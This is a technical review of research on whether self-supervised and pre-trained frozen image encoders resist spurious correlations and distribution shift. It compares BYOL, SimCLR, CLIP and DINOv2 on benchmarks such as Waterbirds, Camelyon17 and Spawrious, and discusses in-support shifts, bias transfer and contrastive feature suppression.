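Most users have no labelled target data, so what matters to them is B, the target accuracy of a source-trained head. The paper's result tables don't list B, but the definition of head bias gives it as B = C − b. On MNIST-CIFAR, this is 84.8 − 33.2 = 51.6% for BYOL and 51.5 − 0.8 = 50.7% for the supervised network.

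The last two columns below are calculated this way from the published tables. The correlation is between the spurious cue and the label in the source data, where the researchers set it.

| Test | Correlation | BYOL, target-trained head | Supervised, target-trained head | BYOL, source-trained head | Supervised, source-trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, vehicle | 1 | 84.8% | 51.5% | 51.6% | 50.7% |
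| CdSprites, shape | 1 | 91.1% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Camelyon17 | Original data | 89.9% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.5 | 86.4% | 81.5% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 1 | 74.8% | 73.4% | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| FMoW, worst region | Original data | 31.3% | 35.6% | 23.4% | 28.7% |
| FMoW, worst region | 0.5 | 32.6% | 32.3% | 24.1% | 26.3% |
| FMoW, worst region | 1 | 27.4% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

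On both synthetic datasets, BYOL's large advantage disappears. Its features still contain the vehicle and the shape, but the source-trained head performs about as well as guessing. The same is true of every other encoder in these two tests. On the original Camelyon17 and FMoW data, BYOL and the supervised network are level on Camelyon17, and the supervised network leads by 5.3 points on FMoW.

A head can fail to use a feature that the encoder has kept. Suppose one frozen feature is +3 for the digit 0 and −3 for the digit 1, while another is +1 for a car and −1 for an aeroplane. In the source domain, the two features always have the same sign. A linear head that starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent weights each feature in proportion to its size, here 3 to 1. For a car next to a 1, the score is then proportional to 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8, and the head predicts "aeroplane".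 Its prediction always matches the digit, so it gets half the vehicles right when digits and vehicles are paired at random. A head trained on random pairs would learn to ignore the digit and could classify every image correctly from the same two features.

In this example, the head prefers the digit only because the digit feature is larger. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since whitening gives the frozen features equal variance and removes the correlations between them before the head is trained.

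The autoencoders on Camelyon17 show most clearly why the choice of head matters. A target-trained head on a variational autoencoder (which adds random noise to its features during training) scored 88.1%, with a shift sensitivity of only 0.5 points. By that measure, the new hospital barely affected the encoder. But its head bias was 39.0 points, so the source-trained head scored 49.1%, no better than chance.

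Some results do favour self-supervised features with an ordinary head. With the correlation in Camelyon17 set to 1, SimCLR reached 79.6%, BYOL 77.0% and SimSiam 73.8%, compared with 67.5% for the supervised network. On the original Camelyon17 data, SimCLR reached 84.4%, 5.0 points above supervised training.

The input-driven argument doesn't explain BYOL's 9.5-point lead very well. If the lead came from information that supervised training had discarded, it should also appear with target-trained heads, but with those BYOL was only 1.4 points ahead. BYOL's target-trained head even did slightly worse than its source-trained one. Results on this dataset are also noisy, with a standard deviation in head bias of 4 points for BYOL and 8 for the supervised network. All three self-supervised methods outperformed the supervised network, so the lead is probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain.

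### The missing untrained encoder

The study did not test a head on an untrained encoder. Its appendix plots a "random baseline" for CdSprites, but this is the 33.3% expected from guessing among three shapes. The 33-point gap between BYOL and supervised features on MNIST-CIFAR could therefore exist because BYOL learned to recognise vehicles, or because supervised training destroyed information that the random starting weights already exposed.

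Supervised training can make a property of the input harder to decode from a network's features than it was at random initialisation. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks on labels that two of these properties predicted perfectly. The networks always represented one of the two much better than the other. In some layers, a linear head decoded the less well represented property less accurately than it did from the same network before training. For example, when colour and shape both predicted the label, training made shape harder to decode.

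The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, in each case the property that was already easier to read from the untrained network. Another set of images showed large letters made up of small letters. A linear head on one untrained network identified the large letters and the small letters with over 60% accuracy each, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

The 51.5% that Shi and colleagues report for the supervised network may therefore be lower than random features would score on the same task. If so, part of BYOL's advantage would come simply from not training on the labels.

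Hermann and Lampinen also trained a small network on lists of zeros and ones containing an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time and a hard one that matched it 90% of the time. The network relied on the easy feature, and the hard one became difficult to read from the network. This seems to conflict with CdSprites, where a correlation below 1 was enough for the supervised encoder to keep shape. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since the network had only 256 training examples and, under the compression account, scarce data favour easy rules.

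Supervised networks may also keep more than their final features show. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze published classifiers and fitted linear heads on earlier layers. When the heads were trained on target data, the best earlier layer of a standard convolutional network beat the last one by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours and 6.3 points on a dataset of faces. For vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points.

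Earlier layers also helped source-trained heads, by about 7 points on the coloured digits and 20 on a related face dataset. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled target data, so their method needs some information about the target. But their results weaken the inference from Shi and colleagues' tests, which examined only the encoder's final output, because a supervised network that appears to have discarded a core feature may still hold it in an earlier layer.

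### Later support and disputes

Other work supports the view in different settings. *Delving Deep into Simplicity Bias for Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) reports that self-supervised learning picks up a more complete set of features, which helps most with classes that have few training images. *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* draws a similar conclusion for microscope images from a test with no trained head, which gives each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. However, its self-supervised encoders learned from an extended dataset, while the supervised network could use only the annotated part, so some of the advantage may come from the extra images.

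Researchers disagree about whether label-free training keeps the core feature. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) concluded that SimCLR-style encoders can drop useful features. Shi and colleagues later attributed this finding to a biased head.

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that spurious cues enter during self-supervised training. They treat each image in a training batch as its own class, with its two views as members. Training then resembles a long series of small classification tasks, which would explain why the features carry over to new tasks. But two views of a cow photograph share the grass as well as the cow, so the grass helps to match them. Under the assumptions of their model, Qiang and colleagues prove that the encoder will use such cues.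 They propose choosing batches in which the background is independent of the image being matched, and this improved results on several shifted test sets.

An encoder that uses grass could still represent the cow, so their proof is compatible with Shi and colleagues' results. It does mean an input-driven objective preserves the misleading cue along with the core feature, and the head has to separate the two.

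Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) challenge this view more directly in *Views Can Be Deceiving*. They trained SimSiam and SimCLR encoders from random weights on datasets with spurious correlations, froze them, and fitted the heads on balanced data in which the correlation no longer held. If the encoders had kept the core feature in a usable form, these heads should have found it. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was only 48.3% for SimSiam and 43.8% for SimCLR. It was similarly low on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading contexts, but about 77% on the face dataset CelebA. The encoders also generally did worse than supervised ones, contrary to the input-driven argument.

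Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the problem to the augmentations. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and measured their errors on augmented images. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3% when telling apart different kinds of bird on the same kind of background, and 11.2% for the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. Cropping and recolouring thus obscure the bird more than the background, which pushes an encoder to group images by background. Rebalancing the data before self-supervised training didn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Across five datasets and three ways of rebalancing, the change ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 19.4.

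The difference from Shi and colleagues' synthetic results may be due to the strength of the correlation. MNIST-CIFAR and CdSprites showed a large self-supervised advantage when the cue was perfect, so the supervised network could fit the labels without the core feature. In Waterbirds the cue has exceptions, which give a supervised network some training signal to learn about the birds. Self-supervised training doesn't use the labels, so an exception such as a waterbird on land provides no signal that the bird matters more than the background.

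## The view that pre-training helps only with inputs the training data never showed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) propose as a rule of thumb that pre-training can help a model extrapolate, for example from photographs of cows to drawings of them, but doesn't correct biases in the labelled data, such as the link between sand and camels. They tested this on fine-tuned networks. The rule applies only partly to frozen encoders, because freezing changes the argument behind it.

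### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A shift is in-support if any input from the target domain could reasonably have come from the source, and only the frequencies change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of telling cats from dogs when 90% of the cats in the source are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the target reverses those proportions, a model that relies on the setting will do badly, even though the source contained every combination of animal and setting.

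A shift is out-of-support if the target contains inputs that the source could not reasonably have produced. An example is training a model on daytime photographs and testing it on night-time ones. Pre-training on more varied images might give the model features that change little with the lighting.

Images of cows on sand are in-support if the source data contained a few of them and out-of-support if it contained none, so a handful of images can determine which kind of shift a dataset tests. Waterbirds tests an in-support shift, because 56 of its training images show a waterbird on land. In-support and out-of-support shifts correspond closely to what Ye and colleagues call correlation shift and diversity shift.

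### What the starting weights can change

The rule comes from a theorem about a linear classifier. The classifier has weights w and gives an input x the score w·x, and each label y is +1 or −1. Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss over the source data:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The theorem makes two assumptions. The source inputs all lie in a subspace W of the input space, which means that some kinds of variation never occur in the source. The loss also has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, training that starts from weights w₀ then ends at

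ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀

where w* lies in W and depends only on the source data, and P⊥w₀ is the component of the starting weights orthogonal to W.

The proof uses the gradient of the loss, which for a single example is −y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)), a multiple of x. The full gradient is a sum of such terms, so it lies in W, and training never changes the component of the weights orthogonal to W. Inside W the loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, w*, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

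The orthogonal component adds nothing to the score of any input in W. Pre-trained and random starting weights therefore lead to the same predictions on every in-support input. Their predictions can differ only on inputs outside W.

Suppose every source input is (1, 0), and nine of eleven have the label +1. The best first weight is then ln(9/2), or about 1.5. The second weight doesn't affect the scores on these inputs, so training leaves it unchanged. Random starting weights of (0.2, −0.7) end at (1.5, −0.7), and pre-trained weights of (0.1, 0.9) end at (1.5, 0.9). Both classifiers give (1, 0) a score of 1.5. On the new input (0.3, 1), the randomly initialised classifier gives 0.45 − 0.7 = −0.25 and the pre-trained one gives 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35, so they predict opposite labels.

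Pre-training helps here only if +1 is the right label for the new input. The theorem shows that starting weights matter outside W, but not that pre-trained weights are better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a case where they are worse. A network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remains sensitive to tennis balls, while a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 is not particularly sensitive to them. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

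The assumption that the loss has a minimum is restrictive because it fails whenever some linear rule gets every source label right. Without the two −1 labels in the example, a larger first weight would always lower the loss, so the weight would grow forever. Large networks can often fit all their training labels. They are also nonlinear, so their loss may have many minima, and the starting weights may determine which one training reaches and so affect predictions even on in-support inputs. The theorem therefore motivates the rule, but the evidence for applying it to real networks has to come from experiments.

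### The experiments on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the usual line of target accuracy against source accuracy to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. They then measured how far above this line 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored, a quantity called effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set that closely resembles the original, no model exceeded 1.80 points, including the largest, which had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. Some of the same models showed substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes.

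Sketches differ from photographs in many ways, so the researchers also built four simpler shifts by altering ImageNet.

| Shift | Source images | Target images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the other 500 supply 80% | The reverse | In-support |
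| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They fine-tuned two vision transformers, one pre-trained to match images with their captions (CLIP) and one pre-trained on labelled images (AugReg). Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. Training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network made no difference to the in-support results. The baseline was weaker than in the first comparison because it came from one architecture measured at different points in its training.

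The pre-trained models did gain some robustness to the spurious tint in one case, when the share of source images with the tint of their class was 90% instead of 50%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such a strong bias is close to an out-of-support shift, because images with any other tint are rare, and that pre-trained models extrapolate better from those few images.

That explanation is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to refute. Waterbirds has a 95% correlation between bird and background, so a gain from pre-training there could count either as a counterexample or as extrapolation from the 5% of exceptions. The explanation also doesn't fit the face dataset CelebA, where only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP to recognise blond hair on that dataset brought very little effective robustness.

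For natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided each target dataset in two. They trained a classifier to tell its images from 100,000 ImageNet images, and used the classifier's output to estimate how much likelier each image was in the source than in the target:

p_source(x) / p_target(x) = [p(source | x) / p(target | x)] × [p(target) / p(source)]

Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support. ImageNet Sketch has 50,889 images, so the last factor is about 0.51, and a sketch counts as in-support if the classifier gives it at least a 28% chance of coming from ImageNet. Only 162 sketches were in-support, along with 588 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons.

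In both datasets, the average effective robustness of the 55 pre-trained models was much higher on the out-of-support images than on the in-support images. The out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. When the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images, the difference shrank but remained large. The in-support figure for sketches is imprecise, since a single model's accuracy on 162 images has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points.

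ImageNet-V2 fits this view less well. The method put 8,080 of its 10,000 images in the out-of-support part, but pre-training barely helped on either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the images are harder to classify rather than more unusual. If so, a classifier can distinguish an image from the source data even when the image poses no extrapolation problem that pre-training could solve.

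### Removing the bias from the labelled data

If pre-training handles extrapolation, the labelled data need to be unbiased but not varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that uses gender as a cue can score well on average but fail on blond men.

They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the other hair colour. A mask restricted the changes to the hair, so age, face and hairstyle no longer predicted the label. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and was more robust, measured by worst-group accuracy, than CLIP fine-tuned on the whole CelebA training set.

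Networks trained from scratch on the edited pairs were also robust relative to their accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images. The pre-trained model also did better on men than its accuracy on women would predict, based on the trend among networks trained from scratch, although neither kind of model was trained on labelled images of men. Editing the images thus removed the bias, and pre-training made up for what the small training set lacked.

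FMoW requires both pre-training and rebalancing, because its target images come from later years and its score is the accuracy on the worst region. Pre-training and reweighting the last layer on balanced data, as in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, each raised effective robustness there, and combining them raised it most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, as one would expect if they address different failures. They corrected more of the same images on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 in which every target image had both a random tint and an unfamiliar black border.

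### Why a frozen encoder is a different case

With a frozen encoder, the head learns from the features g(x) instead of the image x. The theorem still applies to the head, so its starting weights can't affect its predictions on inputs whose features lie in the span of the source features. But the encoder determines the features, and therefore w*. Changing the encoder can change predictions on any image, including in-support ones.

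Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the source photographs show cows and half show camels. One feature encodes the animal's shape and matches the label 80% of the time, because some animals are partly hidden. The other encodes the ground and matches the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each feature is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". A logistic classifier trained on both features converges to a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 on shape and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 on ground, whatever its starting weights. Because the ground weight is larger, the classifier's prediction always agrees with the ground feature. Its accuracy is therefore 90% in the source and 50% in a target domain where the ground is random.

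When a frozen encoder passes on only the shape feature, the head has a single weight of 1.39 and is 80% accurate in both domains. Every combination of animal, shape reading and ground occurs in the source, so the shift is in-support, yet the frozen encoder gains 30 points in the target.

BYOL might produce a gain of this kind on the spurious tint, because its augmentations train the encoder to ignore hue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test this, since both of their models on the synthetic shifts were fine-tuned and neither was trained the way BYOL is. The same reasoning doesn't extend to backgrounds, because their texture survives the augmentations.

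One of their side experiments suggests that changing a pre-trained network less can preserve robustness. They started from CLIP with a head built from the class names. Fine-tuning it with a low learning rate, or for only a few passes through the data, left substantial effective robustness even to the spurious tint. They set these runs aside because accuracy was lower in both domains. A frozen encoder is the extreme case, since it does not change at all, but it is only loosely comparable because the head in those runs began with information from text rather than from biased source labels.

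Freezing doesn't guarantee help with out-of-support shifts either. In the linear case, pre-training can set the weights in a new direction only if the pre-training data vary in that direction. An encoder trained only on the source photographs and their augmented copies has had no more exposure to pen drawings than a network trained from scratch on the same photographs. In MNIST-CIFAR, for example, Shi and colleagues pre-trained BYOL on the source images alone, and a source-trained head on those features scored near chance on the target, where new pairings of digit and vehicle make the shift out-of-support.

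### A theory of contrastive features when class means move

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, offer a theory that covers contrastive encoders such as SimCLR. In this theory, the effect of a domain shift depends on how far the average features of each class move, not on whether the source could have produced a target image.

Let μ be the average feature vector of a class in the pre-training data and μ′ its average in the target domain. The class's shift is δ = μ − μ′. The theory uses a simple head that compares an image's features f(x) with the class averages. For classes a and b, the score is f(x)·(μₐ − μ_b). If the averages move, the score changes by f(x)·(δₐ − δ_b).

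If no feature vector is longer than R and no class average moves by more than ε, the score changes by at most 2Rε. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of score, the loss changes by at most 2LRε. With logistic loss (L = 1), features of length 1 and a shift of 0.1, this limit is 0.2, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing between two classes. With a shift of 0.5, the limit is 1.0, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

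Alvandi and Rezaei add this term to an older bound, which states that a low contrastive loss in pre-training implies a low classification loss. They describe the term as a penalty, but their printed inequality subtracts it, which would make a larger shift look helpful, so only the term's size is informative. The head in the bound uses the target averages, so it is closer to a target-trained head than to one fitted on source labels. The images it classifies are still drawn from the pre-training distribution, so the bound covers the movement of the averages but not every other way the target images may differ.

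Both in-support and out-of-support shifts can produce the penalty. Suppose most cows stand on grass in the training data and on sand in the test data. The average cow features then change only to the extent that the encoder represents the ground. On this account, a frozen encoder can help with either kind of shift if its features don't depend on what changes.

The experiments partly support the theory. Alvandi and Rezaei trained an encoder contrastively on CIFAR-10 and tested it on copies of the images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. With a head built from the original class averages, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the averages moved further from their original positions. They also measured the shift for the four styles in PACS. The table gives their results for a trained linear head on self-supervised features.

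| Style | Shift of class averages | Accuracy, two classes at a time | Accuracy, all seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.43 | 81.5% | 31.3% |
| Art paintings | 4.65 | 76.6% | 25.1% |
| Cartoons | 5.50 | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Sketches | 7.72 | 66.4% | 26.0% |

Alvandi and Rezaei report a strong inverse relationship between domain shift and accuracy, but it holds only when the head separates two classes. With all seven classes, accuracy is far higher on cartoons than on photographs, even though the shift is larger for cartoons. The study included neither an encoder with random weights nor a network trained from scratch, so its results show when contrastive features fail but not whether pre-training helped.

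### Encoders tested on misleading backgrounds

The choice of pre-trained encoder makes a large difference on Waterbirds, an in-support shift, though it should make little difference there if the rule held for every way of using a pre-trained encoder. In 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* compared many pre-trained models on Waterbirds. A large number of them had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, while a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger labelled collection, reached 88.9%.

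Later work found a similar advantage for self-supervised pre-training. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, fine-tuned DINOv2 on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift in which most training dogs are outdoors and all test animals are indoors. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 beat earlier methods designed to remove background biases, but the same architecture pre-trained on ImageNet did not.

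These results count against a strict reading of the rule, but there are other explanations. The earlier methods mostly used an older, smaller architecture. Waterbirds has so few exceptions that it falls in the range where Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a gain. Some of the advantage may also come from pre-training images that resemble the test images. None of these comparisons includes a network trained from scratch.

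In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) fitted linear heads on four frozen encoders, using the full biased training sets of Waterbirds and Spawrious. In Spawrious, each of four dog breeds has its own background in training, such as bulldogs in forests and corgis in deserts, and the test set pairs each breed with another breed's background. The training set contains every breed and background but none of the test combinations, so the shift is out-of-support.

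| Frozen encoder | ImageNet | Waterbirds | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.0% | 95.5% | 78.1% |
| EVA-02 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 50.1% |
| CLIP | 78.7% | 86.0% | 50.4% |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.5% | 74.3% | 35.8% |

The four encoders differ by 6.5 points on ImageNet and by 42.3 on Spawrious, where guessing would give 25%. Cazenavette and colleagues call them all self-supervised, but CLIP learned from captions. DINOv2 and MoCo-v3 learned from images alone, and they came first and last. Training without labels therefore doesn't by itself make a frozen encoder robust to new combinations, even when its features work well on ordinary photographs.

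To see what the heads rely on, Cazenavette and colleagues generated one artificial image per class that would train a head in nearly the same way as the real data. The images made with DINOv2 showed recognisable dogs, while those made with MoCo-v3 showed almost nothing but the background.

Self-supervised pre-training also did better than label-based pre-training in a test on segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and separates the objects in a scene. In *MC-PanDA++* (2026), a network initialised with DINO weights scored 4.2 points higher under domain shift than one pre-trained on ImageNet-1k labels, and 2.5 points higher than one pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. After pre-training, the networks were trained to adapt to the target domain, so the result concerns starting weights rather than frozen features. It also doesn't separate the two kinds of shift.

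Training on source labels can also make an encoder worse on an in-support shift, so freezing it may help. *Freeze then Train* (2022) compared a network's features before and after ordinary supervised training on Waterbirds, fitting a new head on balanced data each time. As the researchers made the core feature a noisier predictor of the label, training improved the network's features less, and with enough noise it made them worse.

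Self-supervised training can do similar damage, which Hamidieh and colleagues attribute to the augmentations. Their model has four equally large groups, such as cows and camels on grass and sand, and augmentation can link images from different groups. Let r be the probability of linking two images from the same group, s of linking different animals on the same ground, i of linking the same animal on different grounds, and o of linking images that differ in both. Contrastive training then produces a ground feature of size √(r + s − i − o) and an animal feature of size √(r + i − s − o).

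If r = 0.50, s = 0.25, i = 0.15 and o = 0.10, the ground feature has size 0.71 and the animal feature 0.55. A head that maximises the margin between the classes gives more weight to the larger feature, even though all four groups are the same size. This would explain why rebalancing the data didn't reliably help.

Hamidieh and colleagues then changed the self-supervised training instead of the data. For one of the two views, they set the smallest weights in the encoder's last layers to zero, so the encoder had to produce features that survived this pruning. With SimSiam, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift, from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds and from 77.5% to 83.1% on CelebA. The encoders were frozen and the heads learned from the same balanced data before and after the change, so the gains came from the features. The new encoder beat ordinary supervised training on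 CelebA but still trailed it, by a smaller gap than before, on the other datasets.

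## The view that pre-training changes which misleading cue is learned

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds measures how much a classifier relies on the background, the one misleading cue that the dataset's designers built in. A classifier could switch from the background to another cue that the benchmark doesn't test. In 2022, Shah and colleagues found that pre-training made networks rely less on one misleading cue and more on another. Their networks were pre-trained with ImageNet labels and then fully fine-tuned, so the result may not apply to frozen encoders trained without labels. Other studies show that those encoders also learn misleading cues, sometimes through a different mechanism.

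### Yellow birds and human faces

Shah and colleagues trained a standard 50-layer network on Waterbirds, starting either from random weights or from ImageNet weights. Pre-training raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 89.1% and worst-group accuracy from 5.7% to 63.9%.

They developed a five-step method called ModelDiff to find out which features each procedure led networks to use. It assumes that networks relying on different features also depend on different training images. For example, if a network recognises a canary by its colour, its prediction depends on other yellow things in the training data, whereas if it uses shape, its prediction depends on birds of a similar build.

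1. Train the network many times, each time on a random half of the training images. For Waterbirds, this took 50,000 networks per procedure.
2. For each test image, fit a linear formula that predicts how well a network classifies it from the set of images that network trained on. The formula has one weight per training image, and a large weight marks an image that matters for this prediction.
3. Scale each list of weights to length 1. From the first procedure's list, subtract the part that points in the same direction as the second procedure's list. The remainder is influence that only the first procedure has.
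4. Use principal component analysis to find combinations of training images that recur in these remainders across many test images.
5. Collect the test images that best match each combination and look for a feature they share.

Suppose there are only two training images, one of a bird with the same shape as the test bird and one of a yellow flower. The weights for the test bird are (0.6, 0.8) when training from scratch and (1, 0) with pre-training. Projecting the from-scratch weights onto the pre-training weights gives 0.6 × (1, 0), and subtracting this leaves (0, 0.8), which has weight only on the yellow flower.

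For networks trained from scratch, ModelDiff picked out a group of test landbirds that were yellow or had yellow objects nearby, while for pre-trained networks it picked out landbirds with human faces in the background.

These groups only suggest a cue, so Shah and colleagues tested each cue by adding it to images. They first pasted in a yellow square 40 pixels wide, covering about 3% of the picture. In the second test, they used roughly 300 faces cut from ImageNet photographs, pasting them into the background so that they didn't hide the bird. They averaged the change in confidence over all 5,794 test images and 500 networks per procedure. The yellow square raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 percentage points in networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4 points in pre-trained ones. A face raised it by up to 4 points in pre-trained networks and had no significant effect on the others.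 Larger patches widened both gaps, and a pre-trained network with 18 layers behaved like the 50-layer one.

The link between faces and landbirds came from Waterbirds, not ImageNet. ModelDiff traced it to training images with people in the background, which both procedures used. Only the pre-trained networks learned the link, probably because they had already learned to represent faces from ImageNet's many photographs of people. On this reading, pre-training gives a network more features it can use, including more misleading ones.

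Comparing predictions alone could have missed this difference, since Shah and colleagues found similar groups with ModelDiff even when they restricted it to test images on which the two procedures agreed. On Waterbirds, though, the change of cue was clearly an improvement, as the new cue had about a third of the old one's effect and worst-group accuracy rose by 58 points.

### Cues that come from the pre-training data

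Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, asked whether a model can learn a misleading cue from the pre-training data alone and keep it after later training on images that don't contain the cue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' result for linear classifiers gives a reason to expect this, since the pre-trained weights that later training leaves unchanged may be misleading as well as useful.

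Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained an 18-layer network on the result, with labels. They then reused the network for several other tasks whose training images had no such squares. The measure was the chance that adding a square makes a correct prediction wrong:

P(wrong with the square | right without it)

A square can cause errors just by covering part of an object, so the researchers compared each network with one pre-trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs.

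Planting a square in the pre-training images made networks more sensitive to it across all the tasks when the encoder was frozen and only a new head was trained. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Planting the square in a small share of the images was enough. Planting it in more images made the original network more sensitive, but there was no clear trend after transfer.

Frozen and fine-tuned networks differed most when the researchers tried to remove the bias by adding squares equally often to every class in the new task. Full fine-tuning on these images corrected the bias, but training a new head on the frozen encoder did not fully correct it.

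Suppose a frozen feature is 1 when an image contains a dog or a yellow square, because the encoder learned both as signs of a dog during pre-training. A cat with a square then has the same value as a dog without one. A head that relies on this feature can't tell them apart, however well balanced its training images are. Fine-tuning can change the encoder so that it represents dogs and squares separately.

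Natural cues from pre-training also persisted. In one experiment, people appeared in every pre-training photograph of a dog and in none of a cat. The researchers then trained the network to tell dogs from cats in photographs without people. Both the frozen and the fine-tuned versions remained highly sensitive to the presence of people.

In another experiment, the pre-training data for an age classifier over-represented older men and younger women. A new head trained on equal numbers of young and old women still associated men with old age. Adding equal numbers of young and old men to the labelled data didn't remove the association either.

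The last experiment used ordinary ImageNet networks with no planted or exaggerated bias. The researchers laid a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 images. The pattern skewed the predictions of networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a class for chain-link fences, whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to it. The tennis-ball example that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite comes from the same experiment.

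Fine-tuning can also add a second misleading cue to the one from pre-training. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a duck classifier. The pre-trained network tends to identify animals by their surroundings, and most ducks in the labelled images are white. After fine-tuning, the network may fail both on ducks away from water and on brown ducks. A network trained from scratch learns only the colour cue.

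Roh and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a language model fine-tuned to recommend films and products. Under 20 kinds of distribution shift, it did worse than both the original pre-trained model and a model trained from scratch. They propose combining the pre-trained model with a small one trained from scratch, since neither should have learned the other's misleading cues.

The image encoders in Salman and colleagues' experiments were trained with labels, which rewarded them for associating squares with dogs. An encoder trained without labels might represent the square as a separate feature, and a head trained on balanced data could then ignore it. But an encoder trained without labels can still learn misleading cues in other ways.

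### How an easy feature suppresses a harder one

A label-free encoder can fail to learn a feature that is clearly visible in every image. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied this problem, known as feature suppression, in SimCLR. For one view of an image, the contrastive loss can be written as

ℓ = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity to the other view of the same image, each s₋ is the similarity to a view of a different image, and τ is a constant. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two output vectors. The loss is low when s₊ is well above every s₋.

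Suppose a batch has two cows and two camels, each on ground of a different shade, cropping is the only augmentation, and τ is 0.5. Three simple encoders then give the following losses.

- An encoder that records only the shade of the ground gives the matching view a similarity of 1 and the other three a similarity of 0. The loss is 0.34.
- An encoder that records only the animal can't tell the two cows apart. The matching view and the other cow both get a similarity of 1, and the loss is 0.82.
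- An encoder that gives equal weight to both gives the other cow a similarity of 0.5. The loss is 0.49.

An encoder that records both the animal and the ground has a higher loss than one that records only the ground, because recording the animal makes the two cows look more alike. Training that chose among these three encoders would discard information about the animal, which a cow classifier needs.

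Encoders with more freedom don't have to make this trade-off, but Robinson and colleagues proved that minimising the loss still doesn't determine which features they learn. For any feature, one encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while separating the feature's values, and another can reach it while suppressing the feature, which means that the outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. A low contrastive loss therefore doesn't show that an encoder has learned to recognise the animal.

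*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) also proves that contrastive learning can get stuck, because it has many local minima that discard much of the information in the input, even when the encoder has many output features.

Chen and colleagues built three datasets to control the competition between features.

- In the first, they laid a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph, in the same nine places, before making the two views. They varied the number of distinct digits.
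- The second shows two handwritten digits on one canvas. One stays 20 pixels wide, while the other ranges from 20 to 80.
- In the third, each photograph comes with a random whole number, stored as extra image channels. Both views share the number, and its range sets how many bits of easy information they have in common.

"Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses" found that a few bits of easy-to-learn information can suppress or even prevent the learning of other features. When an image contains several objects, the dominant one can suppress the learning of smaller ones.

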